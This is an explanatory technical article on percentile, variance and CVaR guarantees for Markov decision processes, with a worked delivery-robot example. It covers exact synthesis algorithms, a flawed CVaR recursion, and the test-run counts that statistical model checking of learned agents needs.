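# Can percentile, variance and CVaR guarantees carry over from small known models to learned agents?

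## What do percentile, variance and CVaR specifications require?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. When the system involves chance, as with a network that loses some messages or a robot on a slippery floor, the requirement usually concerns a probability or an average. Averages can hide rare disasters, so verification researchers have also studied requirements that bad outcomes stay rare, or stay tolerable when they occur. The proofs assume a model small enough to write out in full. Many agents of practical interest learned their behaviour from samples, in environments for which nobody has written down a model. How much of such a proof carries over to these agents is an open question, and the answer depends first on exactly what the requirements are.

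### Decision processes and their returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, an initial state, actions available in each state, a reward for each action, and fixed probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy, also called a strategy or scheduler in verification papers, is the rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the current state only or on the whole history, and it may randomise. Fixing a policy determines the probability of every run, which is a sequence of states and actions. For a finite run, this is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions taken and the environment's probabilities for the transitions that followed.

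Throughout, the return X is the total reward of one run, and higher is better. Other payoffs are possible. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) covers seven, including the discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less, and the long-run average reward per step. Because runs are random, each policy has a distribution of returns, with distribution function F(x) = P(X ≤ x). All the specifications below are conditions on F, so two policies with the same F satisfy the same specifications, even if they behave differently during a run.

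A delivery robot can choose between two routes. The fast route gives a return of 10 on a normal run and 0 after a crash, which happens with probability 0.01. The safe route always gives 9. A robot that maximises expected return takes the fast route, because its mean return is 9.9.

### The definitions

A percentile specification requires the return to reach a value v with at least a given probability:

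P(X ≥ v) ≥ 1 − α.

Here α is the tail level, the fraction of worst runs that the specification sets aside. (Randour and colleagues use α for the required probability itself, which is 1 − α here.) The specification "at least 5 with probability 0.98" has α = 0.02, and the fast route meets it because it returns 10 with probability 0.99. One can impose several such specifications at once, as in Randour and colleagues' example of a trip that must take less than one duration in half of all cases and less than a longer one in 95 per cent.

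The percentile specification can also be stated using the value-at-risk (VaR). *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) defines VaR as the largest value up to which the distribution function F stays at or below the tail level α, VaR_α(X) = sup{x : F(x) ≤ α}. The specification holds exactly when VaR_α(X) ≥ v. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) states this equivalence for losses. At α = 0.05 the fast route has a VaR of 10, because crashes make up only a fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes.

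The variance of X, Var(X) = E[(X − E[X])²] = E[X²] − E[X]², measures its spread. For the fast route it is 99 − 98.01 = 0.99. A variance specification sets an upper limit on Var(X). It makes little sense without a requirement on the mean, because a robot that never leaves the depot has variance 0 and so meets any such limit. A common alternative is to maximise the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

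The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. Many texts write it as E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)], which is correct for continuous distributions and wrong for the robot. Every run of the fast route returns 10 or less, so that expression averages over all runs and gives 9.9. Averaging only over returns strictly below 10 leaves nothing but crashes and gives 0. Křetínský and Meggendorfer show with a similar distribution that the simple definition can even make CVaR fall as the tail level grows, although a wider tail takes in better runs. The remedy is to count only part of the probability mass that sits at the quantile. With v = VaR_α(X),

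CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) · ( P(X < v) · E[X | X < v] + (α − P(X < v)) · v ).

At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of runs on the fast route consist of the 1% that crash, with value 0, and 4% that are ordinary deliveries, with value 10. The CVaR is therefore (0.01 · 0 + 0.04 · 10)/0.05 = 8, which fails the specification "CVaR at least 8.5". The safe route meets it with a CVaR of 9.

The same splitting occurs whenever the distribution is a finite list of recorded runs. Sarykalin and colleagues work through an example with six equally likely scenarios. If each scenario is the return of one run, a tail level of 5/12 covers the two worst runs and half of the third worst, so their weights in the average are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

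CVaR also has a form that does not mention the quantile:

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − E[(b − X)⁺]/α },

where (b − X)⁺ is the shortfall of the return below the threshold b, and zero if there is none. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced this threshold formula for losses with continuous distributions. It holds without the continuity assumption too, as *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes, and Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, give it for returns in the form used here. To see why it works, raise b by a little. The first term grows by that amount, while the expected shortfall grows by that amount times P(X < b). The expression therefore rises as long as P(X < b) is smaller than α and falls once it is larger, which puts the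 maximum at the quantile.

On the fast route, a threshold b between 0 and 10 has an expected shortfall of 0.01b, so the expression equals b − 0.2b = 0.8b. Above 10 it equals 198 − 19b, so the maximum is 8, at b = 10. For each fixed b, the formula contains only an ordinary expectation, which is far easier to estimate or optimise than an average over a tail whose boundary depends on the policy.

| | Fast route | Safe route |
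|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.9 | 9 |
| Variance | 0.99 | 0 |
| Probability of at least 5 | 0.99 | 1 |
| VaR at α = 0.05 | 10 | 9 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 8 | 9 |

CVaR is never above VaR at the same level, so "CVaR at least 8.5" at α = 0.05 implies "at least 8.5 with probability 0.95". The converse is false, and the fast route is a counterexample. The finance literature states all of this for losses and for a confidence level near 1. In that convention, the 95 per cent CVaR of the loss −X is the negative of the CVaR of X at α = 0.05.

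Some work on sequential decisions reapplies CVaR to the remaining reward at every step. Wang and colleagues call this iterated CVaR, distinguish it from the CVaR of the total return, and describe it as more conservative. Here, CVaR refers only to the CVaR of the total return.

### What each specification ignores

A percentile specification limits the probability of failure but not its size. Suppose the robot hits somebody when it crashes, so that the fast route returns −1,000 with probability 0.01. The route still delivers "at least 5 with probability 0.98", but its CVaR at α = 0.05 drops from 8 to −192. Sarykalin and colleagues note that ignoring the size of failures permits large uncontrolled risks but also makes VaR estimates more stable, because the extreme outcomes that are hardest to measure do not affect them. They warn against relying on CVaR, which depends on those outcomes, without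 a good model of the tail.

Variance has the opposite problem because it penalizes good surprises. Suppose one customer in twenty on the safe route gives a tip that raises the return from 9 to 30. No run has become worse, yet the variance is now about 20.9. A variance limit of 1 would reject this route and accept the fast one, even though the fast one sometimes ends in a crash. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that risk measures in robotics should satisfy explicit axioms. One axiom that Sarykalin and colleagues discuss is monotonicity, which requires that an outcome at least as good in every case not count as riskier. CVaR satisfies this axiom, but expected loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation does not.

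In a sequential problem, the defect changes what the agent does. Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, study policies that maximise the mean minus λ times the variance. Earlier work had found that such policies must minimise their future expected reward once they have collected enough, because the variance grows with the square of the distance from the mean. A little extra reward on a run that is already a distance d above the mean raises the variance 2d times as fast as it raises the mean, so beyond d = 1/(2λ) the penalty outweighs the gain. Baier and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the problem remains when the penalty uses the semi-variance, which counts only deviations below the mean. For every λ there are MDPs in which the optimal policy still gives up reward, because collecting more on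 good runs would raise the mean and so increase the shortfall on bad runs. Penalising the absolute deviation instead avoids this, provided that λ is at most 1/2.

CVaR avoids both faults, but it is easy to underestimate how much the result depends on α. For any tail level α of at least 0.01, the CVaR of the fast route is 10 − 0.1/α. Rockafellar and Uryasev give 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the commonly used confidence levels, which correspond to α = 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. At these levels the fast route scores 9, 8 and 0. The first score ties with the safe route, the second is moderately worse, and the third is the same as for a route on which the robot always crashes. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one of these levels, so whoever writes the specification decides much of the result by choosing α.

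CVaR also averages the outcomes within the tail. A route that never crashes, but returns 8 in 5 per cent of runs and 10 otherwise, has the same mean (9.9) and the same CVaR at α = 0.05 as the fast route, which sometimes crashes.

CVaR is also non-linear when policies are mixed. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between its two routes, the mean is the average of the two means, but the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 8.1, below the average of 8 and 9. The worst 5 per cent of the mixture consists of the crashes and of safe runs at 9, while the fast route's good runs fall outside that 5 per cent. Křetínský and Meggendorfer give this non-linearity as one reason why methods for expectations and percentiles do not transfer directly to CVaR, even in the small known models for which exact algorithms exist.

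### Learned agents and access to the environment

A learned agent follows a policy, commonly a neural network, that a training algorithm produced from samples of the environment. It has an F just as a hand-written controller does, but the means to compute F are missing. How much this matters depends on the access that the learner or the examiner has to the environment.

The most informative form is a full list of all states and transition probabilities. The crash probability of 0.01 is then an entry in a table, and the CVaR of 8 can be calculated by arithmetic. Classical verification assumes this form.

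If a simulator can be started in any state, an examiner cannot see the probabilities but can sample from them at will. The theoretical literature calls this a generative model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a model that takes a state and an action and returns an independent draw of the next state. The examiner can put the robot at the dangerous crossing again and again without driving there first. A weaker variant allows restarts only from states already visited. According to *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023), most simulators can support this by saving checkpoints.

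Often only whole episodes are available. The learner submits a policy and receives a run from the initial state, which is the standard protocol of online reinforcement learning in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Most learning algorithms and the physical world work this way. The examiner of the fast route then needs about a hundred deliveries to see each crash.

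The last possibility is a fixed set of past data, where the learner cannot request new samples. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a collection of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. If the company's robots have always taken the safe route, the records hold no information about crashes on the fast one, and adding more records of the safe route will not provide it.

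*A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) points out that the first three kinds of access are ordered, because a full list of probabilities can be used to draw samples, and a simulator that can start from any state can also be run only forwards. A method built for whole episodes therefore also works with the full list, but a method that needs the list cannot be used directly on a physical robot. Past data does not fit neatly into this order, because its usefulness depends on which actions it records.

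### What a PAC guarantee promises

Without the listing, a claim about F rests on random samples, which may be unrepresentative. Such a claim is usually stated as a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, the result is within ε of the truth. The result may be an estimate for a given policy. For example, the computed CVaR of the fast route might be guaranteed to lie within 0.5 of its true CVaR with probability at least 0.95. The result may also be the policy a training algorithm produces, in which case the guarantee is that the policy's value lies within ε of the best achievable. The number of samples needed for a chosen ε and δ is called the sample complexity, and it is calculated mainly using confidence intervals.

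Such a statement contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. In "at least 5 with probability 0.98", the 0.98 refers to deliveries, so a robot that meets the specification may still fail on one delivery in fifty. The 1 − δ refers to the examination. If many examiners each drew their own samples and used the same method, on average at most a fraction δ of them would get a result off by more than ε. An examiner cannot tell from the result whether their own draw was bad. A proof on a full listing has neither ε nor δ, but it holds only for the model as listed.

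A PAC guarantee also depends on assumptions about its samples. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* notes that standard PAC learning assumes the samples are drawn independently from one distribution. Returns from separate episodes meet this assumption if the policy is frozen and the environment stays the same. If the agent keeps learning between episodes, each return comes from a different policy, so the collected returns don't describe the return distribution of any single policy.

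## What can be proven when the environment is small and known?

When all states and transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can compute the return distribution F instead of estimating it. Researchers use this knowledge for two tasks, checking and synthesis. Checking means deciding whether a given policy's F meets the specification. Synthesis means looking for a policy that meets it or showing that none exists.

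Checking a given policy is much easier than synthesizing one. Fixing a policy with finite memory turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has probabilities but no choices. Křetínský and Meggendorfer show that one can decide expectation, VaR and CVaR constraints in a chain in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Their result covers a reward received at the end of a run and the long-run average reward. For the total reward, Elsayed-Aly, Parker and Feng compute the whole distribution in a chain to any chosen accuracy and use it to calculate variance, VaR and CVaR (*Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking*, 2023). Most of the difficulties below arise in synthesis. A learned agent already has a policy, so the theory of checking is the most directly relevant to it.

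### Percentile queries

Randour and colleagues look for a single policy that satisfies several percentile constraints at once, possibly on different rewards such as time and fuel. The table gives the computing time of their algorithms and earlier ones they cite. The "query" is the set of constraints and their thresholds. "Pseudo-polynomial" means polynomial in the values of the numbers, so adding one digit to a deadline can multiply the computing time by a power of ten.

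| Payoff of a run | One constraint | Several constraints, one reward | Several rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest or largest reward, seen once or recurring forever | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial in the model, exponential in the query |
| Long-run average, upper limit | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Long-run average, lower limit | Polynomial | Polynomial in the model, exponential in the query | Same |
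| Sum until a target is reached | Polynomial in the model, pseudo-polynomial in the query | Same, for a single target | Polynomial in the model, exponential in the query |
| Discounted sum, approximate answer | Pseudo-polynomial | Pseudo-polynomial in the model, exponential in the query | Same |

The two versions of the average differ only on runs where the running average does not converge. For every payoff except the discounted sum, the computation time is polynomial in the size of the model when the query is fixed. Randour and colleagues consider this encouraging because queries are typically small and models large.

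If the rewards can be both positive and negative, the problem for sums over several rewards is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every instance. For the discounted sum, nobody knows whether the exact problem is decidable. The algorithm for it leaves a zone of uncertainty around the threshold, which the user can make as narrow as desired by using more computation.

The constraints also bound each probability separately, so a policy that arrives on time with probability 0.95 and stays within its fuel budget with probability 0.95 may do both with probability only 0.90.

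Such policies often have to randomise. Suppose a robot can serve either the northern or the southern customers on a given day, and must serve each group with probability at least one half. Any fixed choice leaves one group with no service, but choosing by a fair coin flip satisfies both constraints. Randour and colleagues use an example like this to show that randomisation is necessary for every payoff they study.

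### The linear program for CVaR

Optimizing CVaR is circular because the best policy depends on which runs are in the tail, and those runs depend on the policy. Křetínský and Meggendorfer avoid this circularity by guessing the VaR. They start with a payoff called weighted reachability, in which a run earns the reward r(s) of the first target state s that it reaches. The delivery robot has this kind of payoff, with the target states "crash" (reward 0), "safe arrival" (9) and "fast arrival" (10).

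Guessing a value t for the VaR turns the problem into a linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities for which fast solvers exist. For each action a, the variable y_a is the expected number of times the policy uses it. For each target s, x_s is the probability of ending there, and u_s is the part of x_s that belongs to the worst fraction α. The conditions are as follows.

- For every state, the expected number of arrivals equals the expected number of departures, and the x_s sum to 1.
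- All of x_s counts towards the tail if r(s) < t, any part of it may count if r(s) = t, and none counts if r(s) > t. The u_s sum to α.
- The sum of u_s · r(s) is at least α · c, which expresses "CVaR at least c". The sum of x_s · r(s) is at least e, which expresses "mean at least e".

The VaR must equal one of the target rewards, so solving one such program per reward is enough, and the procedure takes polynomial time. A solution also gives the policy, because the y_a specify how often to take each action.

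Suppose the delivery robot should maximise its mean subject to a CVaR of at least 8.5 at α = 0.05. Let q be the probability of taking the fast route. With the guess t = 9, the tail contains all the crashes, which have probability 0.01q, and the rest of it consists of arrivals by the safe route. The CVaR is then 9 − 1.8q and the mean is 9 + 0.9q. The best choice is the largest q that meets the limit, which is 5/18, or about 0.28, and gives a mean of 9.25. The guess t = 10 applies only if q is at least about 0.96, where the CVaR never exceeds 8. The guess t = 0 would require crashes in 5 per cent of runs, which is impossible. The optimal robot therefore chooses its route at random before each delivery, because always taking the safe route gives a mean of only 9 and always taking the fast route violates the limit.

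Křetínský and Meggendorfer extend the method to the long-run average. With a single constraint, a policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises is enough. With a mean constraint and a tail constraint together, the policy may have to randomise, and for the long-run average it may also need one bit of memory. Without memory, it would randomise again at every step, so if it had any chance of leaving a region for good, it would be certain to leave eventually. A policy with memory can randomise once at the start and keep to the result. If random memory updates are not available, the same task can require exponentially many memory states, even in an MDP with three states.

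### Why mixing policies can lower CVaR

If the delivery robot chooses between its two routes by a fair coin toss, its CVaR is lower than the average of the two routes' CVaRs. An uneven mixture can be worse than either route alone. A robot that takes the fast route with probability 0.96 has a CVaR of 7.28, compared with 8 for the fast route and 9 for the safe one. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that a mixture's CVaR is never above the average of the two CVaRs, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. In one of their examples, two actions both have a CVaR of 5 at α = 0.2, and every mixture of them has a CVaR below 5.

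A constraint "CVaR at least 5" therefore forces the policy to commit to one of the two actions. Křetínský and Meggendorfer use this to encode 3-SAT, the standard problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical clauses. Each logical variable becomes a state with the actions "true" and "false", and a CVaR constraint on a separate reward prevents the policy from mixing the two. Further constraints require that every clause be satisfied. A polynomial-time algorithm for many CVaR constraints would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, so the problem is NP-hard, and few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist. This hardness result requires the number of rewards to grow with the problem. With a fixed number, the linear programs for weighted reachability still take polynomial time. For the long-run average, the known upper bounds are higher and don't match the NP-hardness lower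 bound.

### Keeping track of the return so far

These CVaR results concern a final reward or a long-run average, neither of which depends on what the agent collected in the first few steps. The total reward does depend on those steps, which adds a complication. Suppose a robot does two jobs. The first gives a reward of 6 or 0 with equal probability. For the second, the robot can choose a steady job that gives 4, or a risky job that gives 10 or 0 with equal probability.

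| Policy for the second job | Mean | Variance | Probability of at least 10 | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always steady | 7 | 9 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Always risky | 8 | 34 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Steady after 6, risky after 0 | 7.5 | 18.75 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Risky after 6, steady after 0 | 7.5 | 24.75 | 0.25 | 4 |

The robot can ignore the first job's reward and still maximise the mean. To reach 10 as often as possible, it must play safe when it already has 6 and gamble when it has nothing. This policy, shown in the third row, also has the highest CVaR and is the only one that meets the variance specification "mean at least 7.5 and variance at most 20". If the model's state records only that the second job is next, a memoryless policy cannot follow the third row. Tossing a coin does not help, since it only mixes the first two rows, which gives a 0.5 probability of reaching 10 and a CVaR of at most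 4.

The remedy is the augmented state, which pairs the environment's state with the return collected so far or the amount still needed. The robot's "second job, 6 collected" and "second job, 0 collected" are then different states, so a memoryless policy can treat them differently.

The optimal CVaR can be computed from the threshold formula max over b of { b − E[(b − X)⁺]/α }. For a fixed b, the task is to minimise the expected shortfall below b, which ordinary dynamic programming does by working backwards from the end of the run. With b = 10, after a first payment of 6, the steady job leaves no shortfall and the risky job leaves an expected shortfall of 2. After a first payment of 0, the steady job leaves 6 and the risky job 5. The lowest expected shortfall is therefore (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so the formula gives 10 − 2.5/0.5 = 5, as in the table. Repeating the calculation for other values of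 b and keeping the highest result gives the optimal CVaR. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues build such a budget variable into an extension of PRISM, a widely used verification tool. They restrict the budget to a grid of values and prove that the policy approaches the optimum as the grid becomes finer.

Including the running total in the state can greatly increase the number of states. If a model has 1,000 states, runs of 200 steps and whole-number rewards from 0 to 10, the total can take 2,001 values, so there are up to about two million augmented states. Tracking a second reward with the same range, such as energy use, raises this to about four billion. If the rewards are arbitrary decimals, different runs may rarely produce the same total, and the number of distinct totals can double at every step, passing a billion after 30 steps. An ordered task, such as "visit the first goal and then the second",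 multiplies the states again, because each state must also include how far the task has progressed.

### CVaR for shortest paths

The problem becomes harder still when a run has no fixed length. Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-Aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, minimises the CVaR of the total cost until an agent reaches a goal. Costs are bad, so here the tail contains the fraction α of most expensive runs. If every step costs 1 and the VaR is n steps, then

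CVaR = n + (1/α) · Σ p_n(s) · e(s),

where p_n(s) is the probability of being in state s after n steps, and e(s) is the expected number of further steps from there. Every run in the tail has already used n steps, and only its expected remainder matters. If each step ends the run with probability one half, for example, a quarter of the runs are still going after two steps and need two more on average, so the CVaR at α = 0.25 is 4.

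After step n the policy can minimise the expected remaining cost. Before that, it has to balance reaching the goal quickly against leaving the unfinished runs in good positions. Minimising the VaR first does not settle this, because a policy with the lowest VaR may leave its slowest runs arbitrarily far from the goal. The policy may also need a long memory. In one of Meggendorfer's examples, batches of runs reach the same choice at regular intervals, and the cautious action is right only for the batch that lies partly in the tail. The policy has to count steps to recognise that batch, and the count can be exponential in the size of the model.

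Meggendorfer gives two exact algorithms. One guesses the VaR and solves a linear program on a copy of the model unrolled to that many steps. The other is a form of value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from its successors' values. For each state, it stores a trade-off curve relating the probability of finishing within n steps to the expected cost that remains afterwards. An ordinary update, which would combine the successors' CVaRs at level α, fails because the bad runs may all pass through one successor. Both algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, and Meggendorfer conjectures that this is unavoidable.

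In practice, the results depend heavily on the model. Meggendorfer tested both algorithms at α = 0.1 on an ordinary desktop computer, allowing the Java program up to 10 GB of memory. The test models included grids in which a robot has to get past a wandering janitor, and the communication protocols FireWire and WLAN.

| Model | States | Mean cost | CVaR of cost | Linear programs | Value iteration |
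|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, width 4 | 1,270 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 2 s | under 1 s |
| Grid, width 16 | 6,396 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 2,373 s | 11 s |
| Grid, width 32 | 12,796 | 35.9 | 40.8 | over 1 hour | 221 s |
| WLAN | 87,345 | 48.0 | 62.3 | out of memory | 1 s |
| FireWire | 138,130 | 166.2 | 167.0 | out of memory | 3 s |

The largest model took 3 seconds, while one with less than a tenth as many states took 221 seconds, so the number of states alone is a poor predictor of running time. Still, the answers are exact, and the models matter to engineers. On the two protocols, value iteration took about as long as minimising the mean alone.

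### Variance

Variance specifications have a similar structure. Dynamic programming can't handle variance directly because the term (E[X])² keeps it from being an expectation. But if the mean is fixed at a guessed value m, "variance at most w" becomes E[X²] ≤ w + m², which is linear in the probabilities of the augmented states. For runs of bounded length, a linear program can then check whether the specification can be met with that mean, and trying a fine grid of guesses gives an approximate answer.

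The augmented model may be enormous, and a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. Given a list of whole numbers and a target K, we can build an MDP in which a fair coin decides whether the run ends at once with a return of K or passes through one state per number, where the agent can collect that number or skip it. The variance is 0 only if every run returns K, so a policy with variance 0 exists exactly when some selection of the numbers adds up to K. Deciding whether such a selection exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Deciding whether a policy can achieve "variance at most 0" is therefore NP-hard for total rewards, even though the original MDP has barely more states than the list has numbers.

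There has been less practical work on the long-run average. Křetínský and Meggendorfer credit Brázdil and co-authors with introducing variance to the study of multi-objective MDPs in 2013. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues mention an algorithm that trades off the expected long-run average against its variance, but note that it was published without an implementation.

### A CVaR recursion that can go wrong

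Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed a different augmentation. (They also interpret CVaR as robustness to errors in the model.) Instead of the return so far, their state records a tail level. The idea starts from the fact that the worst fraction α of runs must divide itself among the successor states. Let z(s′) be the fraction of the runs through s′ that belong to the tail. For returns rather than their costs, the recursion is

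V(s, α) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (γ/α) · min over z of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · z(s′) · V(s′, z(s′)) },

where γ is the discount factor, every z(s′) lies between 0 and 1, and Σ P(s′ | s, a) · z(s′) = α. The minimum picks the division that makes the tail as bad as possible. For a policy fixed in advance, a recursion of this kind gives the correct CVaR.

Chow and colleagues argued that adding a maximum over actions to the recursion gives the best achievable CVaR for every state and every tail level at once. They replaced the continuous range of levels with a grid, interpolated between the grid points, and derived an error bound that shrinks as the grid becomes finer. They tested the method on a map with 3,312 states and 80 obstacles, where 5 per cent of moves went in a random direction. With 21 grid points, the computation took about two hours. As α decreased, the computed paths became slightly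 longer and collisions became less likely.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that CVaR decompositions over tail levels are inherently suboptimal, however fine the grid of levels. Earlier literature had assumed that the order of a maximum and a minimum could be exchanged without changing the result (a saddle-point property), but this can fail.

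For example, suppose a robot can accept either a contract that pays a certain 3.5 or an open assignment. The assignment sends it with equal probability to depot A, which pays 6, or depot B, where it chooses between a certain 3 and a fair coin toss for 12 or 0. Let α = 0.5 and ignore discounting. If the robot takes the certain 3, the worst half of the runs are those through B, so the CVaR is 3. If it takes the coin toss, the worst half consists of the runs that pay 0 and half of the runs through A, so the CVaR is also 3. Randomising between the two gives 3 as well, so the contract is the better choice.

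The recursion gives a different answer. If z is the tail's share of the runs through B, then its share of the runs through A is 1 − z. The recursion minimises

6(1 − z) + max{ 3z, 12 · (z − ½)⁺ }

over z. The minimum is 4, at z = 2/3. Since 4 is more than 3.5, the recursion recommends the open assignment, whose true CVaR is 3.

The recursion makes its two choices in the wrong order. The worst division for the certain 3 is z = 1, and the worst division for the coin toss is z = ½. The recursion fixes z first and then picks the better action for that z, so neither action is evaluated at its own worst division. A real robot at depot B has one policy, which determines which outcomes fall in the tail. Reversing the order can raise the computed CVaR but never lower it, so any resulting error is optimistic. A finer grid only brings the calculation closer to 4. The threshold formula does not have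 this problem, because the maximum over b and the maximum over policies can be taken in either order.

Hau and colleagues also prove that the corresponding decomposition for VaR holds, so the defect does not extend to percentile specifications. A policy found by the CVaR recursion can still be useful, because one can turn it into a Markov chain and compute its actual CVaR, as Elsayed-Aly and colleagues do with the policies from their own approximate method. But the recursion does not establish that no better policy exists, and the value it computes is not a reliable certificate. This is an uncomfortable precedent for work on learned agents, since the model was exact and the error was in a published optimality theorem.

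### What the proofs assume

All the sound results above are theorems about a model, and they apply to a real agent only under three conditions.

- **The probabilities are exact.** The robot's CVaR of 8 on the fast route rests on a crash probability of 0.01. If the true figure is 0.02, the CVaR is 6, and the proof gives no warning.
- **The state space is finite, and somebody has listed it.** The largest model in Meggendorfer's table has 138,130 states. An environment described by 40 yes-or-no features can have about a trillion, before anyone adds the return so far.
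- **The agent executes the policy as computed.** This includes the policy's memory and its randomisation. A robot that rounds the optimal 28 per cent chance of the fast route down to zero loses the extra mean return, and one that always takes the fast route violates the CVaR limit. In the example with two jobs, an agent that cannot observe what it earned from the first job reaches 10 with probability 0.5 instead of 0.75.

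## How many test runs does a tail guarantee need?

An examiner without a list of states and probabilities may still be able to run the agent. If the policy is frozen and the environment doesn't change, the returns of n separate runs are independent draws from the agent's return distribution F, and statistical theory limits how far F is likely to be from the distribution of the recorded returns. Verification researchers call this approach statistical model checking (SMC). They simulate runs and compute a confidence interval for the property being checked, instead of exploring all states. The calculation uses only the returns, so a neural network is no harder to test this way than a lookup table.

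### Counting failures

A percentile specification turns every run into a pass or a failure. For "at least 5 with probability 0.98", a delivery fails if it returns less than 5, and the examiner has to show that the failure probability p is at most 0.02. The number of failures in n independent runs has a binomial distribution, in which p is the only unknown. The Clopper-Pearson interval inverts this distribution. If k runs failed, its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ. (An interval with limits on both sides uses δ/2 for each.)

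With zero failures the equation is (1 − p)^n = δ, so the upper limit on p is 1 − δ^(1/n), or roughly 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. The robot therefore needs 149 deliveries without a failure to show that it meets the specification. An examiner who wants to tolerate one failure has to plan 236 deliveries from the start. For tail levels of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, the shortest tests take 59, 299 and 2,995 runs.

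Good agents often fail such short tests. On the fast route, the robot crashes with probability 0.01 per delivery, which comfortably meets the specification. Yet it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 149 deliveries without a crash. With 1,300 deliveries, the examiner can accept up to 17 crashes, and the robot passes about nine times in ten.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval because it reaches the stated confidence for every p. They found that many statistical model checking tools use intervals based on a normal approximation, some of which reach the stated confidence only on average over all values of p. The textbook version is least reliable when failures are rare, which is the case that matters most in safety testing. With zero failures, its estimated standard error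 is zero, so it would certify an agent as perfect after ten failure-free runs. Other tools use the Okamoto bound, which is valid but uses the same error margin for every p. It would require 3,745 failure-free deliveries, compared with 149 for Clopper-Pearson.

### A band around the whole distribution

CVaR depends on how bad the failures are, so counting them is not enough. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality instead. Let F̂(x) be the fraction of recorded runs that returned x or less. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true F lies within

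Δ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of F̂ at every x at once. This gives a band around F̂, and every distribution inside the band is a candidate for the truth. The most pessimistic candidate is F̂ + Δ, capped at 1. It takes probability Δ away from the best runs and puts it on the worst possible return, L. Making returns worse can never raise VaR or CVaR, so their values for this candidate are lower limits on the true ones. The most optimistic candidate gives the upper limits in the same way.

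For VaR, the limits are simply the quantiles of the recorded runs at α − Δ and α + Δ. For CVaR, the displaced probability Δ takes up part of the tail, and recorded runs fill the rest. If Δ is below α, the lower limit is

( Δ · L + (α − Δ) · Ĉ ) / α,

where Ĉ is the average over the worst fraction α − Δ of the recorded runs. If Δ is α or more, the displaced probability fills the whole tail and the lower limit is L, which the examiner knew before the first run. The bound is therefore trivial until n exceeds ln(2/δ)/(2α²). At 95 per cent confidence, that takes about 740 runs for α = 0.05, 18,400 for α = 0.01 and 1.84 million for α = 0.001.

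Suppose the robot makes 18,400 deliveries on the fast route and 1 per cent of them crash. The half-width Δ is then about 0.01. At α = 0.05, the pessimistic tail consists of 0.01 of probability moved to the worst possible return, L = 0, another 0.01 of recorded crashes, and 0.03 of ordinary deliveries, which return 10. The lower limit is therefore 0.03 · 10/0.05 = 6, while the true CVaR is 8. If the examiner can't rule out a crash that returns −1,000, the same runs give a lower limit of −194. If there is no known worst return, no number of runs gives a finite lower limit, because the outcomes in the missing Δ could be arbitrarily bad.

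The number of runs needed grows as 1/α² here, but only as 1/α for counting failures, because the DKW band has the same width everywhere and the middle of the distribution determines that width. The standard deviation of F̂(x) is √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n), which at F(x) = 0.01 is only a fifth of its value at the median, but the band is no narrower in the tail.

An examiner can recover some of it by choosing a threshold v in advance. Let p be the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the probability of returning less than v. Even if every such run returned L, the CVaR would be at least v − (v − L) · p/α, provided p is at most α. For the same 18,400 deliveries with v = 10, p is about 0.0113 and the lower limit on CVaR is about 7.7 instead of 6. The method works well here because the robot's only bad outcome is a crash, which already has the worst possible return. If failures varied in severity, a single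 threshold would discard too much information.

The DKW band is wide, but it holds for all values at once. The examiner can therefore choose v and α after looking at the data, and can report percentiles, VaR and CVaR together without dividing δ among them.

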